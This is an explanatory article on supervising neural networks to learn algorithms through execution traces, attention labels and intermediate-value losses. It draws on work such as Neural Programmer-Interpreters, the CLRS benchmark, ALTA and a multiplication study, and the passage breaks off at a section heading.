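# Supervising neural networks to learn algorithms when no reference implementation exists

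## What does it mean for a network to learn an algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the right ones. An algorithm, such as the school method for adding two long numbers, is a list of exact instructions that turns every valid input into the right output in a finite number of steps. Researchers have tried to train networks to carry out algorithms since at least the early 1990s.

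Most of this work concerns tasks for which good programs have existed for decades, such as adding, sorting and finding the shortest route on a map. Adding doesn't require a neural network, but tasks like these are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer and at least one right procedure, and so can see where a network goes wrong. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) also gives a practical motive. A route-finding program needs a single number for each road, which someone has to estimate from traffic, weather and accidents. If the estimates are poor, the program's route is provably the shortest for those numbers but may not be the best on the real roads. A network that performs the same steps on richer internal data might lose less information, though it gives up the program's guarantee of correctness.

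### One function, several algorithms

A mathematical function specifies the output for each input. An algorithm also specifies the steps from input to output. Numeroso writes the function as f(a) = b and the algorithm as a chain, a → a⁽¹⁾ → a⁽²⁾ → … → b, in which each arrow is one instruction.

Insertion sort and selection sort compute the same function, but when they sort the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], they have no intermediate list in common. Insertion sort moves through the list from left to right and inserts each number into its place among those to its left, so the list becomes [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] and finally [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest number it has not yet placed and swaps it into the next position, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] and then [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

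The insertion-sort example comes from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 30 textbook algorithms with their intermediate states recorded. Veličković and colleagues call a label on one such state a hint. A trace is the complete record of steps on one input. All sorting algorithms return the same output for the same input, so only the hints distinguish one from another. Veličković and colleagues add that a small set of input–output pairs may not be statistically sufficient to identify the algorithm that produced them.

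### The controller and its interfaces

Comparing a network's steps with an algorithm's requires a network that works in steps. Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, built one from a controller and fixed interfaces. The controller is a neural network and the only part that learns. The interfaces, which the experimenter chooses to suit the task, are an input tape or two-dimensional input grid, with a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an output tape that takes one symbol at a time. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, also used a memory tape, on which the controller can store values and retrieve them later.

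At each step the controller does the same kind of thing. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, write it as a map

δ(q, x) = (q′, y, m),

where q is the controller's current state, x the symbol under the head, q′ the new state, y the symbol to write and m a move: up, down, left, right or stay. More loosely, the map takes a state and an observation to a new state and an action. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has the same form with a tape in place of the grid.

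For addition, such a map needs only a small state. In Zaremba and colleagues' set-up, the two numbers, say 47 and 85, are written one above the other with their right edges aligned, and the head starts on the last digit of the top number. The state has to hold three things: the carry, a digit that has yet to be added to the other digit in its column, and the row the head is on.

| Step | State (carry, digit held, row) | Symbol seen | Writes | New state | Move |
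|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, none, top | 7 | nothing | 0, 7, bottom | down |
| 2 | 0, 7, bottom | 5 | 2 | 1, none, bottom | left |
| 3 | 1, none, bottom | 8 | nothing | 1, 8, top | up |
| 4 | 1, 8, top | 4 | 3 | 1, none, top | left |
| 5 | 1, none, top | blank | 1 | halt | stay |

If the output is filled in from right to left, it reads 132. The carry has two possible values, the held digit has eleven (ten digits or none), and the row has two, which makes 44 states besides the halt state. With eleven possible symbols under the head, a table of at most 484 entries is enough to add two numbers of any length, provided the shorter one is padded with zeros.

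In a neural controller, the state is a list of numbers that the network passes to itself from one step to the next. These numbers need not represent a carry, but the controller needs them to add. When Zaremba and colleagues tried a controller without this memory, it copied and reversed sequences perfectly but failed completely at addition. The zigzag in the table is one of several ways to add. Controllers that learned addition from rewards for correct digits found three different paths over the grid, and all three gave correct sums.

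A head that stands in exactly one place is awkward to train. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, but a tiny change either leaves the head where it is or makes it jump. Attention replaces the jump with a gradual shift. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced it so that a translation network could search the source sentence for the parts relevant to the next word. The network gives every input position i a score sᵢ, turns the scores into attention weights αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which add up to 1, and reads the average of all positions under those weights. With 0.98 of the weight on one digit, it reads almost exactly that digit, yet the weights can still shift smoothly to a neighbour during training. Each read touches every position,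 as Zaremba and Sutskever note, so the computation per read grows with the length of the input. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, consists largely of layers of attention.

### Why longer inputs are the usual test

A network that sorts every training list correctly may have learned a sorting algorithm, or it may have learned a shortcut, a computation that gives right answers on inputs like the training ones but not necessarily on others. The usual way to find out is to test the network on longer inputs than any in training. An algorithm's instructions apply equally to lists of ten and 1,000 items, but a shortcut that relies on some property of short lists will probably fail on longer ones. Correct behaviour on longer inputs is called length generalisation, and *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) describes it as a natural test of whether a model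 has robustly learned the underlying pattern. The CLRS benchmark measures it by training networks on problems with 16 elements and testing them on problems with 64.

Reversing a sequence provides a clear example of a shortcut. The correct procedure has two states: move right until the end marker, then move left and copy. Zaremba and colleagues trained controllers on sequences of up to ten symbols and found that those with a large memory had in effect learned to count, relying on the turn coming after at most ten steps. These controllers made no errors on other sequences of the training length but failed entirely on longer ones, even when training had supplied the correct moves.

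A more recent experiment found both outcomes in a single architecture. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different integers. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly at that length and differed only in their random starting weights. When the experimenters switched off the second attention layer, accuracy stayed at 100% in some networks and dropped to about zero in others. The networks that relied on both layers also sorted much longer lists almost without error, but those that used one layer did not. The networks that used one layer had trouble with numbers that are close together, and could not sort a run of consecutive integers even when the list was short. A long list must contain many neighbours such as 41 and 42,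 while a short list drawn from the same wide range seldom does.

So the longer lists exposed a fault that was already present, but they expose only faults that become more common with length. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched the task to finding the smallest number in a list, the ranking reversed, and the one-layer networks handled long lists better. The two-layer networks failed when many values were close to the minimum, which is more likely in longer lists, while the one-layer networks had more trouble with duplicates. The length test alone would have passed a different kind of network on each task, although both kinds had faults.

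Random tests can miss a fault however long the inputs are. The Neural GPU, an architecture from Kaiser and Sutskever's *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), multiplied binary numbers of up to about 2,000 bits without error, while a more conventional network with attention could not get past 25 bits even in addition. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained addition networks that were right on over 99% of random sums much longer than those in training, but failed when a carry had to travel through many places. On random binary numbers, a carry runs on for k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a random test will hardly ever contain one longer than about 20. Another network multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits nearly perfectly and could compute 2 × 2, but got it wrong when both numbers were padded with a long row of leading zeros.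 Price and colleagues concluded that these networks had not learned the "true algorithm" as well as hoped.

Papazov and colleagues therefore use two separate measures. Probabilistic length generalisation to m digits requires perfect answers on ten random pairs of numbers, five with exactly m digits and five with at most m. The robust version also requires perfect answers on every pair of m-digit numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 999…9 + 111…1, because these had proved to be the hard cases. Their own controller, which learned from traces of sums with at most three digits, passed both tests up to 3,850 digits in binary and 2,450 in decimal, where the computer ran out of memory. This is strong evidence, but it comes from samples. The experimenters had to rely on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two machines of this power agree on every input.

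### Rewarding answers, rewarding steps

End-to-end training rewards only the final output, while intermediate supervision also rewards the steps, typically by penalizing each departure from a recorded trace. Zaremba and colleagues tried both on the same controllers. In one setting, they supplied the correct head movements, so the controller only had to learn which symbol to write. In the other, the controller had to discover the movements by trial and error, earning a reward of 1 for each correct digit until its first mistake ended the attempt. The standard trial-and-error method failed on most of their six tasks. After they made three changes to it, all ten runs on two-number addition succeeded at both 100 and 1,000 digits.

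End-to-end training can work, but the learner must infer a lot from a few bits of feedback. Papazov and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's proof that no learner can identify every computable function from input–output examples alone. A learner that sees the steps has the easier job of finding a finite table like the one for 47 + 85. Papazov and colleagues' controller needed 20 traces to learn binary addition, while the Neural GPU needed roughly 200,000 input–output examples. The two systems also differ in design, so the traces cannot explain the whole gap.

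However, someone has to produce those traces, or at least recognise a right answer. In February 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), asked how to train a network to carry out an algorithm when no existing program performs the task and there is no way to verify the results. He proposed that a reviewer score each step without waiting to see its outcome.

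What it means for a network to learn an algorithm depends on whether the trainer has a reference implementation or a result checker. A reference implementation is a program known to perform the task correctly, which the trainer can run to produce labels. A result checker checks whether a final answer is right, but may not show how to find one.

| Situation | What the trainer can get | Example |
|---|---|---|
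| A reference implementation exists | Traces, right answers, and a check on any answer | Adding two long numbers |
| Only a result checker exists | A verdict on each finished answer | Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number |
| Neither exists | No trace and no verdict | Designing a transit system for a growing city |

A program for the factoring problem in the middle row does exist. It tries every possible divisor, but it would never finish on a number of that size, so it can't produce labels. Checking a proposed answer takes only a moment, because it just means multiplying the two factors. Many practical problems also have answers that are much easier to check than to find. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. For the hardest of these problems, Numeroso notes, the known exact methods take time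 that grows exponentially with the size of the input. In the bottom row, even more time would not help much, because a city could build one design and watch it for thirty years without learning how the rival designs would have performed.

The table has no row for a task with a reference implementation and no checker, because anyone with a correct program can check an answer by running the program on the same input and comparing the results. In complexity theory terms, if a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size), it can also verify an answer in polynomial time. The comparison assumes that each input has a single right answer, but some tasks have several, as when two routes are equally short. A fixed rule for breaking ties removes the ambiguity. Veličković and colleagues require their algorithms to break ties by taking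 the element that comes first in the input.

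## How is a network rewarded for following an algorithm's steps?

When a reference implementation exists, labels for the steps are easy to produce. The experimenter runs the program on many inputs, records the traces, and splits each trace into pairs of a situation and the step the program took in it. Training then raises the probability the network assigns to the recorded step. Each row of the table for 47 + 85 is such a pair. In the second row, the network would receive the state "carry 0, holding 7, bottom row" and the symbol 5, and the label would be "write 2, carry 1, move left".

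The experimenter still has to decide what counts as a step and which parts of each state to record. These choices affect what the network learns and whether anyone can prove that it has learned it.

### Predicting the next subprogram

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, built a controller that works by calling small named programs. For addition, their system (NPI for short) has a scratch pad with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the output, and there is one pointer on each row. The main program, ADD, alternates between ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves the pointers. For 96 + 125, the trace of the rightmost column runs as follows:

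- ADD calls ADD1.
- ADD1 writes 1 in the output row, because 6 + 5 = 11, and calls CARRY.
- CARRY moves the carry pointer one place left, writes 1 and moves the pointer back.
- ADD calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column left.

At each step t, the controller receives an input xₜ with three parts: the symbols under the pointers, the identity of the program now running, and that program's arguments, which are three whole numbers that can specify, for example, which pointer to move. The recorded response yₜ also has three parts: the next program iₜ₊₁, its arguments aₜ₊₁, and a flag rₜ for whether the current program should now stop and return control to its caller. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded responses as probable as possible. For one trace, the quantity to maximize is

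log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ),

and each term in the sum splits into three:

log P(iₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + log P(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + log P(rₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is the controller's memory after it has seen the inputs up to step t. Suppose the controller gives probability 0.9 to the right program, 0.8 to the right arguments and 0.95 to the right decision about stopping. The step then contributes ln(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ −0.38, where a perfect prediction would contribute 0, and more than half of the shortfall comes from the arguments. A score for the finished sum alone would not locate the problem like this.

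NPI needed fewer examples than a conventional network, but not fewer labels. It sorted lists of 20 single-digit numbers almost perfectly after training on eight traces of bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A conventional network that learned only from unsorted lists and their sorted versions needed more than 250 examples. However, each trace contains many labels. In this version of bubble sort, a list of 20 takes 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons, so eight traces contain 3,040 comparisons, as well as all the pointer moves.

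Reed and de Freitas trained NPI on 64 traces for each list length from 2 to 20, 1,216 in all, and then tested it on longer lists. It sorted lists of up to about 60 numbers, while the conventional network failed on lists of more than 25. Above 60 or so, NPI's pointers moved the wrong number of steps, which suggests that it had trouble counting.

On addition problems, NPI made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. But a conventional network trained on twice as many examples, without traces, also reached just over 2,000 digits once the experimenters had reversed the digits and lined up the two numbers so that it received one column at a time. Much of the difficulty of addition seems to lie in bringing the right digits together. NPI learns from its traces to do this by moving its pointers, while the experimenters did it for the conventional network.

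### Traces that make a proof possible

Perfect test results on numbers of up to 3,000 digits don't prove that the network always adds correctly, and the controller's memory is an obstacle to proving it. ADD runs as a loop and carries its memory from one column to the next, so the memory at column 5,000 depends on every earlier column. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) removed this dependence by changing the traces so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself to handle the rest. Each call takes a fixed number of steps however long the numbers are, and nothing carries over from earlier columns because NPI sets its memory to zero whenever a program starts.

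This leaves a finite number of cases to check. Let V be the set of all input sequences that can occur within a single call, P the reference implementation and M the trained network. The statement to verify is

for every i in V, M(i) = P(i).

A run consists entirely of calls, so a network that takes the same next step as the reference in every situation that can arise within a call will take the same steps on every valid input. Cai and colleagues used the reference implementation to work out which observations can follow which, then found a set of ordinary problems that together produce every sequence in V. One of their four tasks was topological sorting, which orders items so that each comes after everything it depends on.

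| Task | Training traces | Problems to check for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with at most three digits | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | 6, on graphs of five or seven items | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, on lists of five | One list of ten numbers |
| Bubble sort, modified | 3, on lists of six or seven | One list of ten numbers |

The trained networks matched the reference on every problem in these sets. The recursive traces also improved ordinary test results. A network that learned quicksort from non-recursive traces sorted 30% of lists of length 20 and 3% of lists of length 30, while one that learned from recursive traces sorted every list tested, up to length 70. But the recursion has to remove every loop. The original bubble sort has three loops, and when Cai and colleagues made only the outermost one recursive, accuracy fell to 10% on lists of length 4.

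A single list is enough for quicksort because the controller receives only four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the current number is less than or equal to the one it is being compared with, and not the numbers themselves. The list [8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7] covers every sequence of these facts that can occur within a call. In the original bubble sort, the controller received the digits, which made V so large that Cai and colleagues replaced them with a comparison before attempting the proof. They had also tried an earlier quicksort program that worked just as well in tests, but its extra functions and observations made the cases too hard to determine.

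The guarantee therefore needs a reference implementation both to construct V and to supply the right step for each case in it. V must also be complete and small enough to check, which Cai and colleagues consider infeasible when the inputs are images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech. Their proof for addition assumes that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, although they say that a somewhat larger set of problems would remove the restriction on zeros. Such assumptions matter because leading zeros exposed the fault in the decimal multiplication network of Price and colleagues. The proof also only shows that the network matches P, so a network that had learned a mistake in P would pass too.

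### One format for thirty algorithms

NPI needs a new set of subprograms for each task, whereas the CLRS benchmark represents all 30 of its algorithms as graphs. Each number is a node in a sorting task, and each place is a node in a route-finding task. A hint can belong to a node, an edge between two nodes or the whole graph. It has one of five types: a number, a category, a yes-or-no mark, a mark that exactly one node carries, or a pointer from one node to another.

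The networks that Veličković and colleagues tested on the benchmark all go through the same cycle. An encoder turns the inputs and the current hints into a list of numbers for each node, edge and graph. A processor, usually a graph neural network, then carries out one step of computation, in which nodes send each other messages and update their own numbers. In one standard version, node i computes

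h′ᵢ = f(hᵢ, maxⱼ mⱼᵢ),

where hᵢ is its current list of numbers, mⱼᵢ is the message from node j, and f is a small trained network. A decoder reads the next hints off the updated numbers, and the cycle starts again with the same weights. At the end, another decoder reads off the final output.

The loss, which training tries to make small, adds up the errors in the output and in the hints at every step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, write it as

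L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint⁽ᵗ⁾.

End-to-end training would keep only the first term.

When insertion sort runs on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], for example, the benchmark's hints represent the current order with pointers, so the network doesn't have to move the numbers. Each number points to the one just before it in the current order, and the first number points to itself. Two more hints, j and i, record how far the scan has got and where the latest number went.

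| Step | Current order | i | j | Predecessor of 5 | of 2 | of 4 | of 3 | of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each row is the label for a prediction made from the row above. At step 3, the number 3 goes between 2 and 4, and three pointers change. For each number, the network assigns a probability to every possible predecessor. If it assigns 0.7 to 3, the correct predecessor of 4, the error for that pointer is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36.

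The textbook procedure has more steps than this table shows. It compares the new number with its left neighbour, moves it one place if necessary, and repeats, which takes ten comparisons for this list. Veličković and colleagues recorded only four steps because a graph network can examine all positions at once. Throughout the benchmark, they tried to choose hints that the network could predict from the previous ones in a single round of messages. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used smaller steps for their sorting network, with at most one swap between neighbours in each.

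The networks trained on 1,000 traces for each algorithm. The best of the original networks averaged about 51% on the benchmark's longer test problems. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a later benchmark, cites several studies suggesting that hints don't necessarily help.

### Teacher forcing

In the cycle above, the network's predicted hints become its input at the next step, but each label is the right next step only from the state that the reference implementation was in. This causes a problem early in training, when most predictions are wrong. Suppose the network puts 4 at the front at step 2 and gets 4, 2, 5, 3, 1. The label for step 3 is still 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, but moving the 3 can't produce that order, because 4 now comes before 2.

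Teacher forcing solves this by replacing the network's prediction with the recorded state before each new step. The network starts step 3 from 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 whatever it predicted at step 2, so each label fits the state the network starts from. NPI's training always uses teacher forcing. The trace supplies the values under the pointers and the current program, even if the controller would have written a different digit or called a different program.

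In a test run, no trace corrects the network, so it has to continue from its own output. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all 15 steps right for a list of 16 in 86% of cases, but all 63 steps for a list of 64 in only 53%. These figures are probably optimistic, since the network's first mistake may put it in a state that didn't occur in training.

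Veličković and colleagues compromised by supplying the recorded hints at each training step with probability 0.5, so that the network also practised continuing from its own predictions. Some of its labels then have the same fault as the label for 4, 2, 5, 3, 1. The test runs also depended partly on the reference implementation, because the number of hints in the reference trace determined how many steps the network took. NPI has to learn when to stop, and Veličković and colleagues note that a separate network could decide this in their set-up.

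### Traces of compiled programs in transformers

A transformer can learn from the same kind of record. One way is to write the trace out as text. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the CLRS traces to text for language models and lets the user choose which parts to print. Another way is to label the values passed between the transformer's layers, but this requires knowing which values should represent which part of the algorithm.

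*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) obtains this correspondence with a compiler, which turns a program written in the ALTA language into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Each program variable has its own place among the numbers passed between layers, so running the program on an input gives the correct value of every variable at every position, before and after each part of a layer.

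They tested training on these traces with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One of their programs goes from left to right and combines each digit with the result so far. For the string 101, the first position already holds the correct result, 1. The first layer sets the second position to 1, because a 0 doesn't change the count, and the second layer sets the third position to 0, because a second 1 makes the count even. Every layer uses the same weights.

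The network had to learn only part of this procedure. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP then updates each position separately. Shaw and colleagues used the compiler to set the attention weights and trained only the MLP, using pairs of correct inputs and outputs from the traces. As with teacher forcing, the training inputs never contained the network's own mistakes.

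The training strings had up to 20 digits and the test strings had 21 to 40. Shaw and colleagues compared traces from three parity programs, all of them correct:

- A left-to-right program that finds the neighbouring digit by its position number. The networks trained on its traces failed on longer strings, because training had never set the weights for position 21 and beyond.
- A left-to-right program that always looks one place to the left, without using position numbers. Networks with these traces succeeded at every length tested.
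- A program that counts all the ones in a single layer and then looks up whether that count is odd. Networks with these traces could handle longer strings, but only if the strings contained no more ones than those in training.

A complete and correct trace can still leave part of the algorithm undetermined. For example, if no training string has 25 ones, no step in any trace shows what to do with a count of 25. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change the program's behaviour on some training input. They prove that when the program is minimal and the training loss includes a penalty on large weights, slightly changing any single compiled MLP weight would increase the loss. This no longer holds when the program isn't minimal. Even with a minimal program, training may miss the compiled solution, since other solutions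 can also be stable.

This lets an experimenter predict failures before training, by removing from the program everything the training inputs don't require and testing what is left on longer inputs. For parity, the stripped-down programs succeeded and failed in the same places as the trained networks. Shaw and colleagues' addition program passes this check even if the training sums have at most three digits. Transformers that learned parity end to end behaved like the counting program, although in principle they could have learned the program that looks one place to the left.

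### What the experimenter has to supply

All of these methods start with a working program, but the experimenter also has to choose which states to record and how much should happen in one step.

| Method | Working program | Recorded states | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPI | A procedure divided into subprograms | Symbols under the pointers, current program and arguments | One call, write or pointer move |
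| NPI with recursion | The same procedure, rewritten to call itself | Digits or yes-or-no comparisons | As in NPI, with memory starting afresh in each call |
| CLRS benchmark | A textbook algorithm | Hints on nodes, edges or the whole graph | One round of messages |
| ALTA | A program in the ALTA language | Every variable at every position | One layer, with its attention already set |

The program that produces the labels can use information that the network doesn't have. Reed and de Freitas also trained NPI to turn pictures of cars to a standard view. The network received only the pixels and the target angle, but the experimenters had made the pictures from 3D models, so they could work out the correct camera movements. NPI succeeded about 89% of the time on cars that were not in the training set. Trace training is therefore useful for tasks where the network's input is messier than the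 program's, as long as someone can produce clean inputs for the program during training.

Choosing the states can be difficult even for a familiar algorithm. Veličković and colleagues left merge sort out of their benchmark because it needs extra memory as it runs, and it was unclear whether the network should have that memory from the start or create it along the way. They also left out tasks for which they could not reliably generate correct outputs on large inputs. This excluded NP-hard problems, which include many practical scheduling and routing tasks. For some of these problems, a result checker could replace the trace, but it would not label the intermediate steps.

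## How is a network rewarded for looking at the right inputs?

A trace records which input the algorithm reads at each step. Attention supervision uses this part of the trace as a separate label. Training penalizes the network for reading from other positions, regardless of what it does with the contents.

### The loss for a single read

For a head that stands on exactly one cell, the label is a move, such as "down" in the first step of 47 + 85. Training is ordinary classification, as with NPI's pointer moves, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the controller gives to the correct move. The loss is differentiable even though the head jumps between cells, because the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and the trace determines where the head goes next.

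With soft attention, the network reads an average over all positions, so the label is a target distribution α̂ over positions. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's attention weights α:

L_att = −Σᵢ α̂ᵢ ln αᵢ.

If the algorithm reads one position, the target is 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so only one term of the sum remains. A weight of 0.7 on the right position gives a loss of 0.36, and a weight of 0.2 gives 1.61. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score sᵢ is αᵢ − α̂ᵢ. When the right position's weight is 0.2, training therefore pushes its score up with a strength of 0.8 and every other score down in proportion to its own weight.

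If the algorithm reads two positions, the target weight can be 0.5 on each. The loss then has a minimum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, reached only when the network gives both positions equal weight. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.20, even though all the weight is on the correct positions.

A simpler loss would add up the weight outside the permitted positions, but it would be zero for a network that put all its weight on the 4 and ignored the 9. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in a system meant to look at a signer's hands and face. The supervised layers concentrated on a few small areas, and the translations scored slightly worse than those of a system with no attention loss. Comparing the whole attention distribution with a target avoided the collapse and improved the translations.

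Training normally adds the attention loss to the output loss, L = L_output + λL_att, where λ sets the balance between them. Putting more weight on attention can lower performance. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), which trains a language model's attention to match a teacher's, the average test score fell from 34.0 with λ = 0.5 to 32.9 with λ = 1 and 31.8 with λ = 2.

### Supporting facts and word alignments

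The idea is older than the transformer. Memory Networks, introduced in 2014, store the sentences of a text and choose which ones to read before answering a question. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) tested them on very short stories, such as "Dan picked up the key. Dan went to the cellar. Where is the key?" The training data included the answer and marked the supporting facts, the sentences needed to reach it. At test time, the network had to find these sentences itself. The original version first picked the sentence that best matched the question, then the one that best matched the question and that sentence together.

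On questions with two supporting facts, this network answered 100% correctly, compared with 20% for a conventional recurrent network that learned from answers alone. With three supporting facts, the original Memory Network also fell to 20%, because it could make only two reads. Versions with a variable number of reads scored 99% or 100%, so the labels were useful only to a network that could make as many reads as the question required.

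Memory Networks also needed the labels because they took the single best match, which blocks backpropagation just as a jumping head does. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) used soft attention instead and trained on questions and answers alone. According to *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017), the two approaches had almost equal error rates on questions with one supporting fact. The best network without labels was wrong 8.3% of the time with two facts and 21.9% with three, while the network trained with labels made no errors on either. That network had some other advantages, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

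Where nobody had marked the supporting facts, researchers sometimes guessed them from the answer. *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015) trains a network to fill in missing words in children's books. It looks at the passages around the correct word and treats the one the network already scores highest as the supporting passage. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) looks for database facts that would produce the known answer and discards the question if it finds none. Both methods require correct answers, and a passage can contain the right word without being evidence for it.

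Machine translation had a better source of labels. Older translation systems relied on aligners, programs that work out which source word corresponds to each word of an existing translation. In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) ran an aligner called GIZA++ on 1.8 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and trained a translation network's attention to match its alignments. When an English word had several Chinese counterparts, they divided the target weight evenly among them. When it had none, they used the counterparts of the nearest English word that had any.

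The translations improved by an average of 2.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for overlap with human translations. The attention also moved closer to human word alignments, with the error rate falling from 50.6% to 43.3%. GIZA++ had an error rate of 30.6%, so its labels were useful despite their errors. It had the advantage of using the finished translation, whereas the network has to choose where to look before it generates the next English word. *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) also reports gains in translation and alignment.

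Liu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with two other losses and found that it scored 0.4 to 0.6 BLEU points higher. But in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020), where the network turns questions into database queries, the squared difference between the weights and the target did slightly better than cross-entropy. The choice of loss seems to matter less than having the labels.

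### Why right answers may not be enough

In principle, the output loss rewards looking in the right place, since a network that reads the wrong digits will usually give the wrong answer. But this signal may be missing at the start of training, when attention is spread almost evenly. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that a small shift towards the right attention pattern can leave the output loss unchanged to first order, so backpropagation gives no gradient in that direction.

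In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) measured how much learning where to attend holds up training. Their small transformer received 16 numbers and had to add each one to the number before it, modulo 17. The loss stayed almost flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The share of attention on the right positions started to rise before the drop and eventually went from near zero to about 0.8. Training finished sooner when they multiplied the attention on those positions by ten from the start, and took much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. Copying the attention weights from a finished network into a new one and training only the later parts removed the plateau, but copying the finished MLP instead did not remove it.

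Directing a network's attention to the right inputs can determine whether it learns the task at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. With rows of 512 cells, no network made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the three relevant cells, the networks began to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

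Both experiments changed the attention directly instead of rewarding the network for producing it. A network trained with an attention loss has to learn to find the right positions itself, because nobody will supply a bonus when the network is in use. The results therefore show how much the right attention helps, but they don't show how easily a loss can teach it.

### The multiplication study

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, added a loss whose labels were values rather than positions. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, using 80,800 examples. With only the products as labels, it got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. A 12-layer transformer did no better. The two-layer network learned the three lowest digits and the highest, but not the four in between.

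The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on the most pairs of input digits. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero. The school method computes a running sum for each place k,

ĉₖ = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the place before. The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 47 × 85 this gives:

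| Place | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 5 = 35 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 5 = 76 | 3 | 79 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum whenever the network was about to write a digit. The extra loss is the average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)² over the eight digits and the two heads, where zₖ is the prediction and ĉₖ is the running sum. With this loss added, the same small transformer reached 99% accuracy.

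The labels don't include positions, but a head can't output the running sum unless it receives information from the relevant digits. As a result, first-layer heads came to attend to pairs of digits that the method multiplies together, and second-layer heads collected the results. One second-layer head also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

Direct attention labels might have been harder to get right. Bai and colleagues analysed another network, which had reached 100% accuracy by training on written working that they gradually deleted. To produce the hundreds digit, its second layer looked at the position of b₂, among others, where first-layer heads had already gathered a₀, a₁, b₁ and b₂. An attention loss that rewarded the second layer for looking at a₁ directly would have penalized this network despite its perfect accuracy. To write suitable labels, the experimenter has to know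 in which layer each read should happen and where the network will keep its intermediate results.

The running sums are easy to calculate because the school method is a reference implementation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is specific to multiplication and hope a more general fix exists.

### What a correct read leaves undetermined

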